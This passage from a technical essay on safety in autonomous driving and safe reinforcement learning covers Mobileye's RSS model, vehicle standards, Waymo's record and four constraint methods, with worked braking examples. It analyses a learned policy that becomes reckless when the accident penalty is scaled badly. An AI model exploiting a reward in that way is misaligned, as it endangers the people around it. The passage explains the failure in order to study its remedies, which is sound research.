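Most of that figure comes from the thousandfold improvement, which they borrowed from the standards for air bags and aircraft. For a car that only matches human drivers, their method gives 30 million miles. That is well below RAND's 275 million, partly because they did not ask for 95% confidence and partly because they assumed a death rate for human drivers about three times as high as RAND's. Kalra and a RAND colleague, David Groves, argued later in 2017 for allowing cars that were only moderately safer than human drivers, because waiting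 for nearly perfect ones would lead to more deaths.

A car company has reasons to want more than a moderate improvement in safety. Toyota estimated that its roughly 100 million vehicles travel about a trillion miles a year. At the American death rate, that would mean about 10,900 deaths a year. If Toyota's software had been driving, lawyers could try to blame the company for every one.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had two further objections to test driving. A company can collect easy miles on empty roads, and it has to start counting again after any change to the driving software. They also doubted that simulation solved the problem. Engineers might show that a simulator predicts one policy's accident rate perfectly, then change the policy so that it occasionally does something odd that confuses human drivers. If the simulated drivers don't get confused, the resulting crashes won't appear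 in the simulation. This seriously complicates DARPA's hope of cutting physical trials by a factor of a thousand.

Car companies wanted a mathematical model of safe driving that both the industry and regulators would accept, and they wanted regulators to help set the model's parameters early.

### Learned desires and a planner that doesn't learn

A year earlier, the same three people had worked on a related problem in reinforcement learning. In *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016) asked how large a penalty a learning system would need before it stopped having accidents.

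A policy can make up for a penalty with other rewards, and it needs little extra reward to do so when accidents are rare. For example, a car learning to overtake might score between -1 for a complete failure and 1 for a complete success, with an accident subtracting 100 points. If a reckless policy has one accident in every 10,000 attempts, accidents lower its average score by 0.01 points. If recklessness also turns one more attempt in every hundred from a complete failure into a complete success, it raises the average by 0.02 points, so the system learns to be reckless.

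A bigger penalty would fix this, but it would also make learning very hard. To keep accidents below one in a billion, the penalty has to be much more than a billion points. The variance of the score, a measure of how widely results spread, is roughly the probability of an accident multiplied by the square of the penalty. Here it would exceed a billion, even though the scores of ordinary attempts differ by at most two points. The system would also need about a billion attempts, on average, to have one accident.

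Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore took safety out of the learning by splitting the policy in two. The first part learns by trial and error and produces "desires": a target speed, a position across the road, and whether to give way to, go ahead of or keep clear of each nearby car. The second part is a planner that does not learn. It scores possible paths by how well they fulfil the desires and picks the best one that breaks no hard constraint. For example, the path may not leave the road or come close to where another car is about to be.

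They tried this on a double merge, where cars join from both sides and some must cross to the other side before the road divides. If the learned part chose to go ahead of one car and give way to the next, the planner would look for a path that reached the crossing point at least half a second before the first car and at least half a second after the second. The system first learned by imitating human drivers, then trained in a simulator with two groups of cars. One group learned while the other's policy stayed fixed, and the groups swapped roles over ten rounds.

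The evidence that it worked is limited. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues provided videos but no crash rates. They called the test a demonstration rather than a reproducible experiment because the planner, the simulator and some of the data belonged to the company.

The safety guarantee also had a gap. In the demonstration, each path covered only one second, and the planner relied on a prediction of where the other cars would go. A car travelling at 20 m/s and braking at 8 m/s² needs 2.5 seconds to stop, so a path could be free of collisions for the full second and still leave the car unable to avoid one afterwards.

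The split also affected what counted as a safety problem. The learned part handled comfort and strategy, and the hard constraints handled safety. The reward included other drivers' comfort, but if that term were wrong, the car might learn to force its way in ahead of every hesitant driver at the merge and still count as safe, as long as it kept its distance.

### How far behind is far enough?

In 2017 Mobileye replaced the prediction with a worst-case assumption. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues built their new model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, from five common-sense rules. The simplest is not to hit the car in front, and others include not cutting in recklessly and taking care where visibility is poor.

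To find the smallest safe gap, imagine that the front car suddenly brakes as hard as the model assumes it can. The rear car takes a moment to respond, and in that moment it may even be speeding up. It then brakes at some guaranteed minimum rate until it stops. The gap is safe if the cars still don't touch. In symbols:

gap = v·t + ½·a·t² + (v + a·t)² ÷ 2b − w² ÷ 2B

Here v is the rear car's speed, w the front car's speed, t the response time, and a the rear car's greatest acceleration during that time. The rear car brakes at b or harder, and the front car at no more than B. If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero.

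Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, or about 45 miles per hour. The rear car takes one second to respond, and may accelerate at up to 2 m/s² during that time. It then brakes at 4 m/s² or more, while the front car brakes at 8 m/s² or less. In the worst case, the rear car travels 20 metres during the response time, plus 1 metre from accelerating. It then needs 22² ÷ 8 = 60.5 metres to stop from 22 metres per second. The front car stops in 20² ÷ 16 = 25 metres, so the safe gap is 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres.

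The answer changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Assumption changed | Safe gap |
|---|---|
| None | 56.5 m |
| Front car brakes at no more than 6 m/s² | 48.2 m |
| Front car could stop instantly | 81.5 m |
| Rear car responds in 0.2 seconds | 31.1 m |

For comparison, a driver who stays two seconds behind the car in front, as driving instructors often advise, leaves 40 metres at this speed. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledged that more cautious assumptions cover more of what could happen, but that a car cannot drive in normal traffic if it assumes every vehicle ahead could stop instantly. They therefore wanted regulators to set the values.

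The proof that the rule works is short. While the gap is safe, the rule doesn't restrict the car. When the gap becomes unsafe, the car has its response time and must then brake until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The formula guarantees that this is always soon enough to avoid a collision, and the same argument applies the next time the gap becomes unsafe. The car can also work out the limit for each nearby vehicle separately and follow the strictest, which keeps the computation small. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover to confirm that the lengthwise part of the model rules out collisions, then turned the model into code in a way that preserved the proof.

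None of this depends on how the rest of the car works. A learned policy can suggest any manoeuvre, and the rule only limits how the car acts on it. The Simplex architecture of the 1990s was attractive for the same reason.

### Safe means not to blame

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues promised that a car following their rules would never cause a crash. They could not promise that it would never be in one, because a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, with others on every side, can do nothing if one of them swerves into it. The only way to rule that out is to leave the car parked. Their goal was therefore the car Pratt wanted, and they considered Rus's hope for a car that never crashes impossible.

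The model's definition of "cause" comes from the duty of care, a principle in negligence law that requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. A driver may assume that other people will behave within reason, and the model sets numerical limits on what counts as reasonable. If two cars get too close, each has a "proper response", and a car that fails to make it is responsible for any crash that follows.

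This can assign responsibility oddly. Suppose a child runs into the road and the driver in front brakes at 9 m/s², slightly harder than the model allows for. The car behind is exactly 56.5 metres back and does the minimum the rule requires. The front car stops in about 22 metres instead of 25, so the car behind would have needed 59.3 metres to stop in time, and it hits the front car. Read literally, the definition treats the car behind as having driven safely and holds the front driver responsible, because the proper response was to brake at no more than 8 m/s².

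A regulator could avoid this result by choosing a higher braking limit. But any finite limit leaves some crashes in which a car follows all the model's rules and still hits someone.

For Mobileye, then, harm depended on who had broken the rules first as well as on the physical state, so two identical collisions could count differently. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), a later logical analysis of the model, restates its rules as an obligation to avoid aggressive driving and a permission to drive assertively. The line between aggressive and assertive driving depends on what a particular society accepts.

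Reasonable care is a more human idea of safety than a list of positions to avoid, but the company also needed a rule it could check. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues required their interpretation of the law to match how people understand it, allow useful driving, and let engineers prove efficiently that a car obeys it. To meet the last requirement, they had to define reasonable care in terms of distances, speeds and accelerations. Some questions a judge can ask, such as whether a driver should have noticed that a cyclist looked drunk, are much harder to turn into a formula.

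Car makers' ideas about safety also reached academics they did not fund. In *Correctness Guarantees for the Composition of Lane Keeping and Adaptive Cruise Control*, Xu, Grizzle and colleagues (2016) note that the law treats adaptive cruise control as a convenience feature. They nevertheless treated its following distance as a safety constraint because this was "consistent with how an OEM [car maker] would treat it". The National Science Foundation, a civilian agency, funded the work. It also funded the same group's *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016), which used cruise control to demonstrate control barrier functions, now one of the field's main methods.

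### What the vehicle standards ask for

The industry already had a safety standard when Mobileye published its model. ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a broken chip or a software bug, and requires engineers to trace each requirement from the safety goal to the code and tests. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues pointed out that a car with no faults can still make a terrible decision.

Learned components fit ISO 26262 rather badly. Under its 2018 second edition, engineers grade each hazard by how serious the injuries could be, how often the situation arises and how easily a driver could keep control. The worse the grade, the more thoroughly they must check the software. For an ordinary program, they can confirm that the tests have run every line, but a neural network may have only a few hundred lines of code and many millions of learned numbers, none of which corresponds to a requirement such as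 "recognise a pedestrian at night".

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers cars that are dangerous even though nothing has broken. The cause may be a camera that performs poorly in low sun, a driver who misuses the system in a foreseeable way, or an incomplete specification. Engineers classify situations as known or unknown and as hazardous or not, then try to reduce the hazardous ones, both known and unknown. This work includes looking for mistakes in the specification itself, a form of validation that Neema's briefing did not call for.

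UL 4600, first published in 2020 and in its third edition by 2023, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires the maker to write an assurance case and gives long lists of subjects the case must cover, including where the training data came from and what happens when the vehicle meets something unlike that data. It sets no pass mark. After launch, the maker must keep watching for signs that an assumption in the case was wrong. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, is a specification just for AI in road vehicles. Under it, makers set safety requirements for the learned component and argue that its data and tests are good enough to meet them.

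Some of Mobileye's approach has also become part of a standard. Intel, which bought Mobileye in 2017, offered the model as a starting point for IEEE 2846, and an Intel engineer chaired the group that wrote it. The standard, published in 2022, lists the assumptions a safety model has to make about other road users, such as how hard the car in front might brake, but doesn't set values for them.

ISO 26262 defines harm as physical injury or damage to people's health. Safe reinforcement learning often uses a very similar definition. The definition predates ISO 26262, which car makers adapted from IEC 61508, an older industrial electronics standard written with chemical plants and factory machinery in mind as well as vehicles.

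### How driverless services make their case

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, uses an assurance case but also counts miles and crashes, an approach Mobileye considered hopeless. In 2023 it published its framework for arguing that its cars pose no "unreasonable risk", a phrase that also appears in ISO 26262's definition of safety. By early 2026 it had reported 127 million driverless miles, with about 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

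That is less than half of RAND's 275 million miles, too little to show whether the cars kill fewer people, but it is a lot of evidence about injuries. Waymo collected most of it while carrying passengers, which is closer to the pilot studies that Kalra and Paddock recommended than to a test before release. Waymo also changed its software along the way and pooled the results. If each change restarts the count, as Mobileye argues, the total is less impressive, but an improvement this large would be surprising if some of the versions had been much worse than human drivers.

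Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government's safety principles must aim for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is a higher standard than average human driving, which includes people driving drunk or looking at their phones.

Crash statistics also leave out some behaviour that people care about. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. The cars hit none of the children, so injury counts would not have revealed the problem. School officials in Austin found it in footage from cameras on the buses.

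## How do the main methods define safety?

A car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. Its brakes can slow it by at most 5 m/s², so it needs 20² ÷ (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. If the obstacle is 50 metres away, the car has 10 metres to spare. At 40 metres, it must brake fully at once. At 35 metres, it will hit the obstacle at about 7 m/s even with full braking.

Safe reinforcement learning has four main methods for keeping a learned policy from crashing. A constrained Markov decision process limits the average harm the policy causes. Reachability analysis, control barrier functions and shields replace or rule out individual actions that would make a crash unavoidable.

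### A limit on average cost

In a constrained Markov decision process, the designer writes a cost function as well as a reward function. The cost function scores harm, for example 1 for a crash and 0 for everything else. The problem is then to find a policy π that will

maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where J(π) is the expected total reward over a run, J_C(π) is the expected total cost, and d is a limit the designer chooses. There can be several costs, each with its own limit.

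Suppose a run ends when the car crashes. The expected cost is the proportion of runs that end in a crash, so setting d to 0.01 allows one crash in a hundred runs. The limit applies to the average over all the policy's runs, so it doesn't set a distance at which the car must brake. A policy that brakes perfectly in 99 runs out of 100 and drives straight into the obstacle in the other one meets the limit.

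The designer could set d to zero, but no number of crash-free runs can prove that a policy never crashes, which is the same problem Kalra and Paddock raised about test miles.

Researchers usually discount later rewards and costs, so each step counts slightly less than the one before. Discounting makes the mathematics easier and is reasonable for money, but it is a rather odd way to count crashes. With a typical discount factor of 0.995, a crash 500 steps into a run counts only about 8% as much as a crash at the start.

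Some of the seven formulations that Wachi and colleagues compare are stricter than a limit on expected cost. One limits the probability of ever entering an unsafe state during a run, and others require the policy to stay within the cost limit with probability one. But they list expected cost among the most popular, and they explain this by its mathematical form rather than by its applications. Expected cost has the same form as expected reward, so researchers can add the two with a suitable weight and reuse existing algorithms. A limit on the probability of ever entering an unsafe state is much harder to handle directly, and most researchers approximate it.

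Safety limits that hold on average are popular at least partly because they are convenient. A car company worried about lawsuits would presumably prefer a limit that held in every run, which is evidence that sponsors' interests don't fully explain the choice.

### Constrained Policy Optimization

Training a policy under such a limit is hard because the algorithm changes the policy after each batch of practice runs to earn more reward, and nobody knows whether the changed policy will stay within the limit until it has run. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, proposed a way to predict this from the runs already made. They wanted the policy to stay close to the limit throughout training, not just at the end.

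The algorithm first runs the current policy, π_k, and records the rewards and costs. From these it estimates the "advantage" of each action, which is how much more total reward the policy could expect by taking that action instead of behaving as usual. It estimates a cost advantage in the same way. For the car, braking at 45 metres would have a negative cost advantage because it makes a later crash less likely.

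The algorithm then looks for a new policy π that will

maximise the average of A(s,a)

subject to J_C(π_k) + (average of A_C(s,a)) ÷ (1 − γ) ≤ d

and D(π, π_k) ≤ δ

Here A and A_C are the reward and cost advantages, and γ is the discount factor. The averages are over the states the old policy visited and the actions the new policy would choose in them. The second line predicts the new policy's cost.

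The prediction can be wrong because a policy that acts differently will also end up in different states. A car that has learned to overtake will meet oncoming traffic that it never met under the old policy. The third line reduces this error by keeping the new policy similar to the old one. D measures how much their choices differ on average, and δ caps the difference. If estimation errors have already pushed the policy so far over the cost limit that no similar policy is predicted to meet it, the algorithm ignores the reward for one step and only reduces the cost.

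Achiam and colleagues proved a bound on how badly an update can break the limit:

J_C(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ · ε ÷ (1 − γ)²

The quantity ε is the largest expected cost advantage, in either direction, of the new policy's actions in any state. In their experiments δ was 0.01 and γ was 0.995, which makes the bound roughly d + 5,600ε. This is very loose, because a robot that incurred a cost of 1 at every step forever would have a discounted total of only 200. The bound is therefore informative only if ε is below about 0.035. Achiam and colleagues also derived an update that would provably respect the limit, but set it aside because its steps would be too small to be practical. The case for the algorithm therefore rests mostly on the experiments.

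### Circle and Gather

The experiments used two simulated tasks. In Circle, a robot earned reward for running around a large circle but incurred a cost of 1 for every step outside a strip through the middle. For the simplest robot, a moving point, the circle had a radius of 15 and the strip extended 2.5 to either side of the centre. There were no walls, so the robot could learn about the boundary only from the costs. The other robots were a four-legged "ant" and a simple humanoid.

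In Gather, the robot receives a reward of 10 for each apple it collects and a cost of 1 for each bomb. In the version where the robot is a moving point, each run has two apples, eight bombs and 15 steps. The cost limit is 0.1, which allows roughly one bomb in ten runs.

Constrained Policy Optimization kept costs close to the limit in every task. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, trained on the reward alone, exceeded the limit, which confirmed that pursuing the reward conflicted with staying within it. A rival method that gradually adjusts the weight on the cost usually met the limit by the end of training, but sometimes exceeded it earlier. For instance, when the ant learned to run, its costs rose faster than the method adjusted the weight.

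Achiam and colleagues also tried fixed penalties. In the Circle task with the ant, a penalty weight of 1 produced a policy that earned high reward but incurred very high costs. A weight of 5 produced a policy that avoided costs but never learned to earn any reward. These results support Bista's warning that designers may scale a penalty badly.

With the moving point, the new algorithm matched the limit almost exactly. The algorithm succeeded, but the robot in Gather kept hitting about one bomb in every ten runs because the limit allowed it. A car trained in the same way with d = 0.01 would probably crash about once in a hundred runs if driving more cautiously reduced its reward.

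The designer has to supply the reward function, the cost function, the limit and an environment where the algorithm can practise. Unlike the other three methods, this one doesn't need equations for how the car moves, which is a great advantage when nobody knows them. But the algorithm learns about costs by incurring them. That is fine in a simulator, where most of this work stays, including Safety Gym, a popular set of test tasks that Achiam later helped to build.

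### Can the car still stop?

Reachability analysis starts from the failure set and works backwards. The designer writes a function l(s) that is positive in acceptable states and negative in the failure set. For the car, l can simply be the distance to the obstacle. The method then computes a second function:

V(s) = min{ l(s), max over a of V(f(s,a)) }

where f(s,a) is the state that follows when the car takes action a in state s. V(s) is the smallest margin the car will ever have, starting from s, if it always takes the best available action. The "max" picks the best action and the "min" keeps a record of the worst moment.

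If the car brakes fully from 50 metres away, its distance from the obstacle at one-second intervals will be 32.5, 20, 12.5 and finally 10 metres, where it stops. The smallest of these is 10, so V = 10. From 35 metres, the same braking gives 17.5, 5, −2.5 and −5 metres, where a negative distance means that the car would have to pass through the obstacle. So V = −5, even though l is still 35. The car has not hit anything yet, but no action can now prevent a collision.

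A computer doesn't know the best action in advance, so it can start by setting V equal to l in every state, then apply the formula repeatedly until the values stop changing. This usually requires a grid covering all possible states. With 100 values for each quantity, the grid has 10,000 entries for a car described by distance and speed, and a trillion for a machine described by six quantities.

Real brakes are also less predictable than this. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) treats safety as a game between the controller and a disturbance, which stands for everything missing from the model. The controller chooses actions to maximize V, and the disturbance acts within set bounds to minimize it. If a wet road could reduce the car's braking by 1 m/s², the worst-case stopping distance would rise from 40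 to 50 metres, and a car 50 metres away would have no margin left.

Once V is known, the safety filter is simple. While V is positive, the learned policy can take any action. When V reaches zero, the filter replaces the policy's action with the safest one available. As with the Simplex architecture, the learning component can be of any kind.

### A quadrotor learns to fly near the floor

Fisac and colleagues tested this on a quadrotor, a small four-rotor helicopter, in a room with motion-tracking cameras. A separate onboard controller kept it level, so it only had to learn to move up and down. Its state was its altitude and vertical speed, and the failure set was every state below the floor or above 2.8 metres. The task was to move repeatedly between heights of 1.5 metres and 10 centimetres.

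The first experiment began with every adjustable number in the learned controller set to zero and the quadrotor released in mid-air. The quadrotor fell until the filter commanded full thrust, just before it was too late to avoid the floor, and then hovered a little above it. Control passed rapidly back and forth between the filter and the controller, which still could not fly. After about 40 seconds the controller managed to climb. The quadrotor never hit the floor, and after about 60 seconds it was roughly following the target heights, with the filter intervening only on steep descents.

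The filter slowed learning because, while it was in control, the flight data showed little about how the policy's own commands would have worked.

The first experiment also relied on the cautious assumption that unmodelled forces would change the vertical acceleration by no more than 1.5 m/s². In the second, the quadrotor estimated those forces from its own flight data. Its initial estimate, based on only ten seconds of flight, was too optimistic. The quadrotor soon measured forces near the edge of the estimated range, so a further check handed control to the filter until there were more data.

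In the third experiment, Fisac and colleagues assumed a range of ±2 m/s², which was ample for normal flight, and then switched on a fan near the floor. With the check running, a lighter quadrotor detected that the airflow did not match the model's predictions and kept away from the disturbed region. Without the check, it hit the ground several times.

For this method, the designer has to supply the failure set, equations for how the machine moves, and either a bound on the disturbance or a way to estimate one. The researchers also supplied the target heights, but the filter did not use them.

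### Limiting how fast the margin shrinks

A reachability filter can leave everything to the last moment. A control barrier function makes the car begin to brake earlier and more gently. The designer chooses a function h that is positive where the car is safe. For the car,

h = D − v² ÷ 2b

where D is the distance to the obstacle, v the speed and b the strongest possible braking. This is the car's spare distance, and in this simple case it equals V. The difference lies in what the controller does with it. It has to satisfy the condition

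rate of change of h ≥ −αh

where α is a positive number that the designer also chooses. When h is large, it may fall quickly. As h approaches zero, it must fall more and more slowly.

To see what this means for the brakes, let u be the braking the car applies. The distance D shrinks by v metres every second. Braking also shortens the distance the car still needs to stop, by v·u/b metres every second. So h changes at a rate of −v + v·u/b, and the condition becomes

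u ≥ b × (1 − αh/v)

With α = 1, a car at 50 metres has h = 10 and must brake by at least 5 × (1 − 10/20) = 2.5 m/s². At 40 metres, h = 0 and it must brake at the full 5 m/s². At 35 metres, h = −5 and the formula requires 6.25 m/s², which the brakes cannot deliver.

If the car starts at 50 metres and never brakes harder than it has to, its spare distance falls from 10 metres to 3.7 after one second, and the required braking rises to about 3.9 m/s². The spare distance shrinks at a rate proportional to what remains, so it never reaches zero, which is essentially the proof that the method works. A smaller α makes the car more cautious. It would have to start braking at 80 metres with α = 0.5, at 60 metres with α = 1, and at 50 metres with α = 2. All three values prevent the crash, so the choice depends on comfort and how far the designer trusts the model.

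Ames and colleagues introduced this condition because some earlier barrier methods were too strict and did not allow h to fall at all. Under those methods, this car would have to brake fully at any distance from the obstacle, even a kilometre away.

Many times a second, a computer solves a small optimisation problem to find the force on the wheels that brings the car closest to its desired speed without breaking the barrier condition. If it can't do both, it lets the car miss the desired speed. Because the limit tightens gradually, the car avoids the rapid switching that the quadrotor went through near the floor.

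Ames and colleagues simulated a car travelling at 18 m/s, with a desired speed of 22 m/s, 150 metres behind another travelling at 10 m/s. They first used h = D − 1.8v, where D is the gap in metres and v is the following car's speed in m/s, based on the rule of thumb that the gap in metres should be half the speed in kilometres per hour. The following car sped up, then slowed down behind the other and kept its gap, but only by accelerating and braking harder than passengers would find comfortable. They then limited acceleration and braking to a quarter of gravity and derived a new h that accounted for the limit. The car braked earlier and still kept its gap. If the car in front is stationary and the 1.8-second gap is left out, one version of the new function reduces to D − v²/(2b), where b is the maximum braking deceleration.

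A poor choice of h can make a dangerous state look safe. By the 1.8-second rule, a car travelling at 20 m/s towards an obstacle 38 metres away has h = 38 − 36 = 2, which is positive and so counts as safe, but the car needs 40 metres to stop. Ames and colleagues avoided this by working through the physics of each problem by hand. For lane keeping, they applied the same stopping-distance formula to sideways motion, with 0.9 metres of room on each side and a limit on the car's sideways acceleration. They left open how to find such functions for machines in general.

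So the designer supplies h and α, the equations of motion, the limits of the brakes and engine, and the desired speed.

### Shields built from logical rules

Some requirements are hard to express as a distance. For example, a driver should signal for a few seconds before changing lanes, and whether the driver has done so depends on what happened earlier. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) therefore write safety rules in temporal logic, a formal language with terms such as "always", "next" and "until". They define safe reinforcement learning as "learning an optimal policy while satisfying a temporal logic safety specification", both in training and in use.

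The running example is a 100-litre hot-water tank that must never overflow or run dry. To reduce wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change. Water flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second while the valve is open, and flows out at 0 to 1 litres per second. The learner tries to use as little energy as possible.

To build the shield, a computer combines the rule with a rough model of the tank and treats the result as a game. The environment determines how the water level changes, within the model's limits, and the controller chooses whether to open or close the valve. The computer finds every state from which the controller can keep to the rule forever, whatever the environment does. The shield allows only actions that are certain to lead to another such state. For example, it forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because up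 to 6 more litres could flow in before the valve is allowed to close again.

The reasoning is much like that of reachability analysis, but it uses a finite list of states and rules that can refer to the past. Suppose the car chooses once a second between coasting and braking fully. At 60 metres it may coast, because it will have 40 metres left at its next choice, which is enough to stop. At 50 metres the shield permits only braking, because coasting would leave the car 30 metres away and unable to stop.

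Engineers can put the shield before the policy, where it supplies a list of permitted actions, or after it, where it replaces forbidden ones. In the second arrangement, they must also decide whether to penalize the policy for its original choice or give it the reward for the replacement action. Either way, the trained policy may still choose unsafe actions, so Alshiekh and colleagues keep the shield running after training.

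In one of their experiments, a simulated car learned to drive clockwise around a block without hitting a wall. The world was a square 480 pixels wide, and the car moved 3 pixels per step and could turn by up to 7.5 degrees. It earned a reward for each clockwise step and a penalty for each anticlockwise one. The shield received only information about which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall, which gave about 20 steps' warning. A computer built the shield in two seconds. Without it, the car gradually improved but was still crashing at the end of training. With the shield, and no penalty for replaced actions, the car never crashed and also learned faster.

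The shield's guarantee holds only while the environment behaves as the model allows. In the game that produces the shield, the controller automatically wins if the environment does something the model excludes. This rule is reasonable, since no controller can prepare for everything. But if a burst pipe filled the tank at 5 litres per second, a rate the model excludes, the controller would win even though the tank overflowed. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for an approximate model the main downside of their method, and argue that it is unavoidable whenever the safe actions depend on the state of the environment.

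The designer's list here consists of the rule, the rough model, the labels that connect the model to the real machine, and the reward.

### The same car under each method

For the car heading towards the obstacle at 20 m/s, the three methods that act on individual actions give these results:

| Distance | Spare distance | Reachability filter | Barrier function, α = 1 | Shield, one decision per second |
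|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 20 m | no restriction | no braking required | may coast or brake |
| 50 m | 10 m | no restriction | brake at 2.5 m/s² or more | must brake fully |
| 40 m | 0 m | must brake fully | must brake fully | must brake fully |
| 35 m | −5 m | too late | too late | too late |

The reachability filter can wait until 40 metres to act only if it checks continuously. The shield in this example has to act earlier because it checks once a second and gentle braking is not one of its available actions.

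A limit on expected cost would add nothing to any row, because it applies only to the average over many runs. The other methods rule out the crash in every run, but only if the brakes, road and sensors match the designer's description. It isn't obvious which is better for a real car. A designer who relies on such a guarantee but underestimates the effect of ice may still have more than one crash in a hundred runs, and won't have measured the rate.

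### What the designer has to supply

| Method | What counts as harm | Description of the state | Model of the machine | The goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained Markov decision process | a cost function and a limit, d | anything the cost function can use | none, but many practice runs | a reward function |
| Reachability analysis | a failure set, through l(s) | a few physical quantities, such as altitude and speed | equations, with bounds on the disturbance | any learned policy, whatever its reward |
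| Control barrier function | a function h and a number α | physical quantities that appear in the equations | equations, with limits on braking and steering | a desired speed, or another controller |
| Shield | a rule in temporal logic | labels, such as "wall within 60 pixels" | a rough model with finitely many states | a reward function |

None of the four methods checks whether the goal in the last column is the right one. The robot should run in a circle, the quadrotor should visit two heights, the car should travel at 22 m/s, and the simulated car should go clockwise. Leaving the goal unchecked is sensible for test tasks, which exist to try out the safety method. On a real road, though, a car could satisfy all four methods and still take its passenger to the wrong town.

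The methods differ more than the second column suggests. Reachability analysis and barrier functions favour defining safety as avoiding physical harm, because they need to predict how the state will change. Engineers have good equations for how a car's speed changes when it brakes, but none as good for how frightened its passengers are. The other two methods lack this restriction, since a cost function can be any number that someone can compute, and a shield can enforce any rule about events that someone can label. Alshiekh and colleagues, for example, shielded a player of the Atari game *Seaquest* with two safety rules. One forbade the submarine to surface with plenty of oxygen left and no rescued divers on board, which concerns playing well rather than avoiding damage.

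The mathematics therefore explains only part of the focus on collisions. It explains much of the focus for reachability and barrier functions, but for expected costs and shields, the focus came mostly from the examples researchers chose, which a sponsor can influence. By contrast, researchers neglected the goal in all four methods, although the sponsors of these papers ranged from the civilian National Science Foundation to DARPA. That fits better with a habit the researchers shared than with a demand from any one funder.

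### Recent work

Newer research has relaxed some of these requirements, mainly those on the model and the state. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) lists shields for environments the system can only partly observe, for systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switches, and for groups of agents. It also cites work that replaces the fixed backup action with a planner that tries to make progress on the task while staying safe.

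Pranger and Könighofer are concerned that hardly anyone uses shields. The theory is well developed, but few reinforcement learning researchers apply it because doing so takes expertise in formal logic and a lot of engineering. Their software, TempestPy, lets a researcher build a shield and attach it to a standard training program with a few lines of code.

Their shields also work with probabilities. For each action in each state, the software computes the risk, meaning the probability of eventually entering an unsafe state if the system takes that action and then behaves as safely as it can. The shield permits the action if the risk is no higher than a threshold. Their sample code sets the threshold at 5% and looks 15 steps ahead. If every action is too risky, as it would be for the car at 35 metres, the shield permits the least risky one.

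This brings shields somewhat closer to limits on expected cost, since both now allow some risk. However, the threshold applies to each decision separately. A policy that took ten separate 5% risks in one run would have about a 40% chance of reaching an unsafe state, even though the shield would have allowed each action. A designer who wants no more than one crash in a hundred runs would have to choose a much lower threshold or combine the shield with a limit on risk over the whole run.

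The user still has to provide a model of the environment, a safety property, a threshold and a function that translates the system's observations into states of the model. Pranger and Könighofer generate the model automatically for a set of small grid worlds, but they say that building one for any other environment can take considerable effort. The translation function matters just as much as the model. If it maps an icy road to the state for a dry one, the shield's risk calculation will be correct only for a dry road.

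Since 2025, researchers have also begun to learn failure sets from camera images, so they don't have to describe every failure in coordinates, though someone still has to decide which images show a failure. The goal has changed least. TempestPy calculates risk from the model and the safety property, without using the reward function.

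## Who paid for the papers, and what do publication counts show?

DARPA and the car companies said what they wanted from research. We can look for evidence of whether researchers changed their work in response in the most cited papers and their funding acknowledgments.

To avoid picking papers that suit an argument, this section uses a mechanical rule. A paper qualifies if it proposes or tests a way of keeping a learning system safe and is cited by at least three of four surveys that cover much of safe reinforcement learning. The surveys are those by Brunke and colleagues, Gu and colleagues, and Wachi and colleagues, and *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which deals with methods that apply a limit at every step instead of on average. Textbooks, surveys and general-purpose learning algorithms are excluded. At least thirteen papers qualify.

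| Paper | Where most of the authors worked | Example task | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012 | Berkeley | exploring a grid world | be able to get back to the start |
| Sui and others, 2015 | Caltech, ETH Zurich | recommending films; stimulating patients' spinal cords | keep every trial's result above a threshold |
| Achiam and colleagues, 2017 | Berkeley | running in a circle; gathering apples | stay in a strip; avoid bombs |
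| Berkenkamp and others, 2017 | ETH Zurich, Toronto | balancing a pendulum | stay where recovery is possible |
| Alshiekh and colleagues, 2017 | Texas, Graz, Bremen | crossing a grid; driving; *Seaquest*; filling a tank | obey a logical rule, such as "never hit a wall" |
| Fisac and colleagues, 2017 | Berkeley | flying a quadrotor up and down | don't touch the floor or ceiling |
| Dalal and others, 2018 | DeepMind | steering a simulated ball and spaceship | stay inside a boundary |
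| Pham and others, 2018 | IBM | reaching with a robot arm | don't hit obstacles |
| Liang and others, 2018 | MIT | simulated robot locomotion | keep average cost below a cap |
| Wachi and others, 2018 | Tokyo, Caltech, NASA | exploring a planet's surface | keep off unsafe ground and be able to return |
| Cheng and others, 2019 | Caltech, Michigan | balancing a pendulum; following a car | limit the angle; keep a gap |
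| Ray and others, 2019 | OpenAI | moving simulated robots around hazards | keep average cost below a cap |
| Thananjeyan and others, 2021 | Berkeley | moving robots and handling objects | avoid states that are likely to lead to a violation |

Twelve of the thirteen papers mostly limit where a machine goes or how it moves. The exception is the 2015 paper by Sui and others, where a bad outcome is a film the viewer dislikes or spinal stimulation that works badly. None of the papers limits the damage from a wrong goal.

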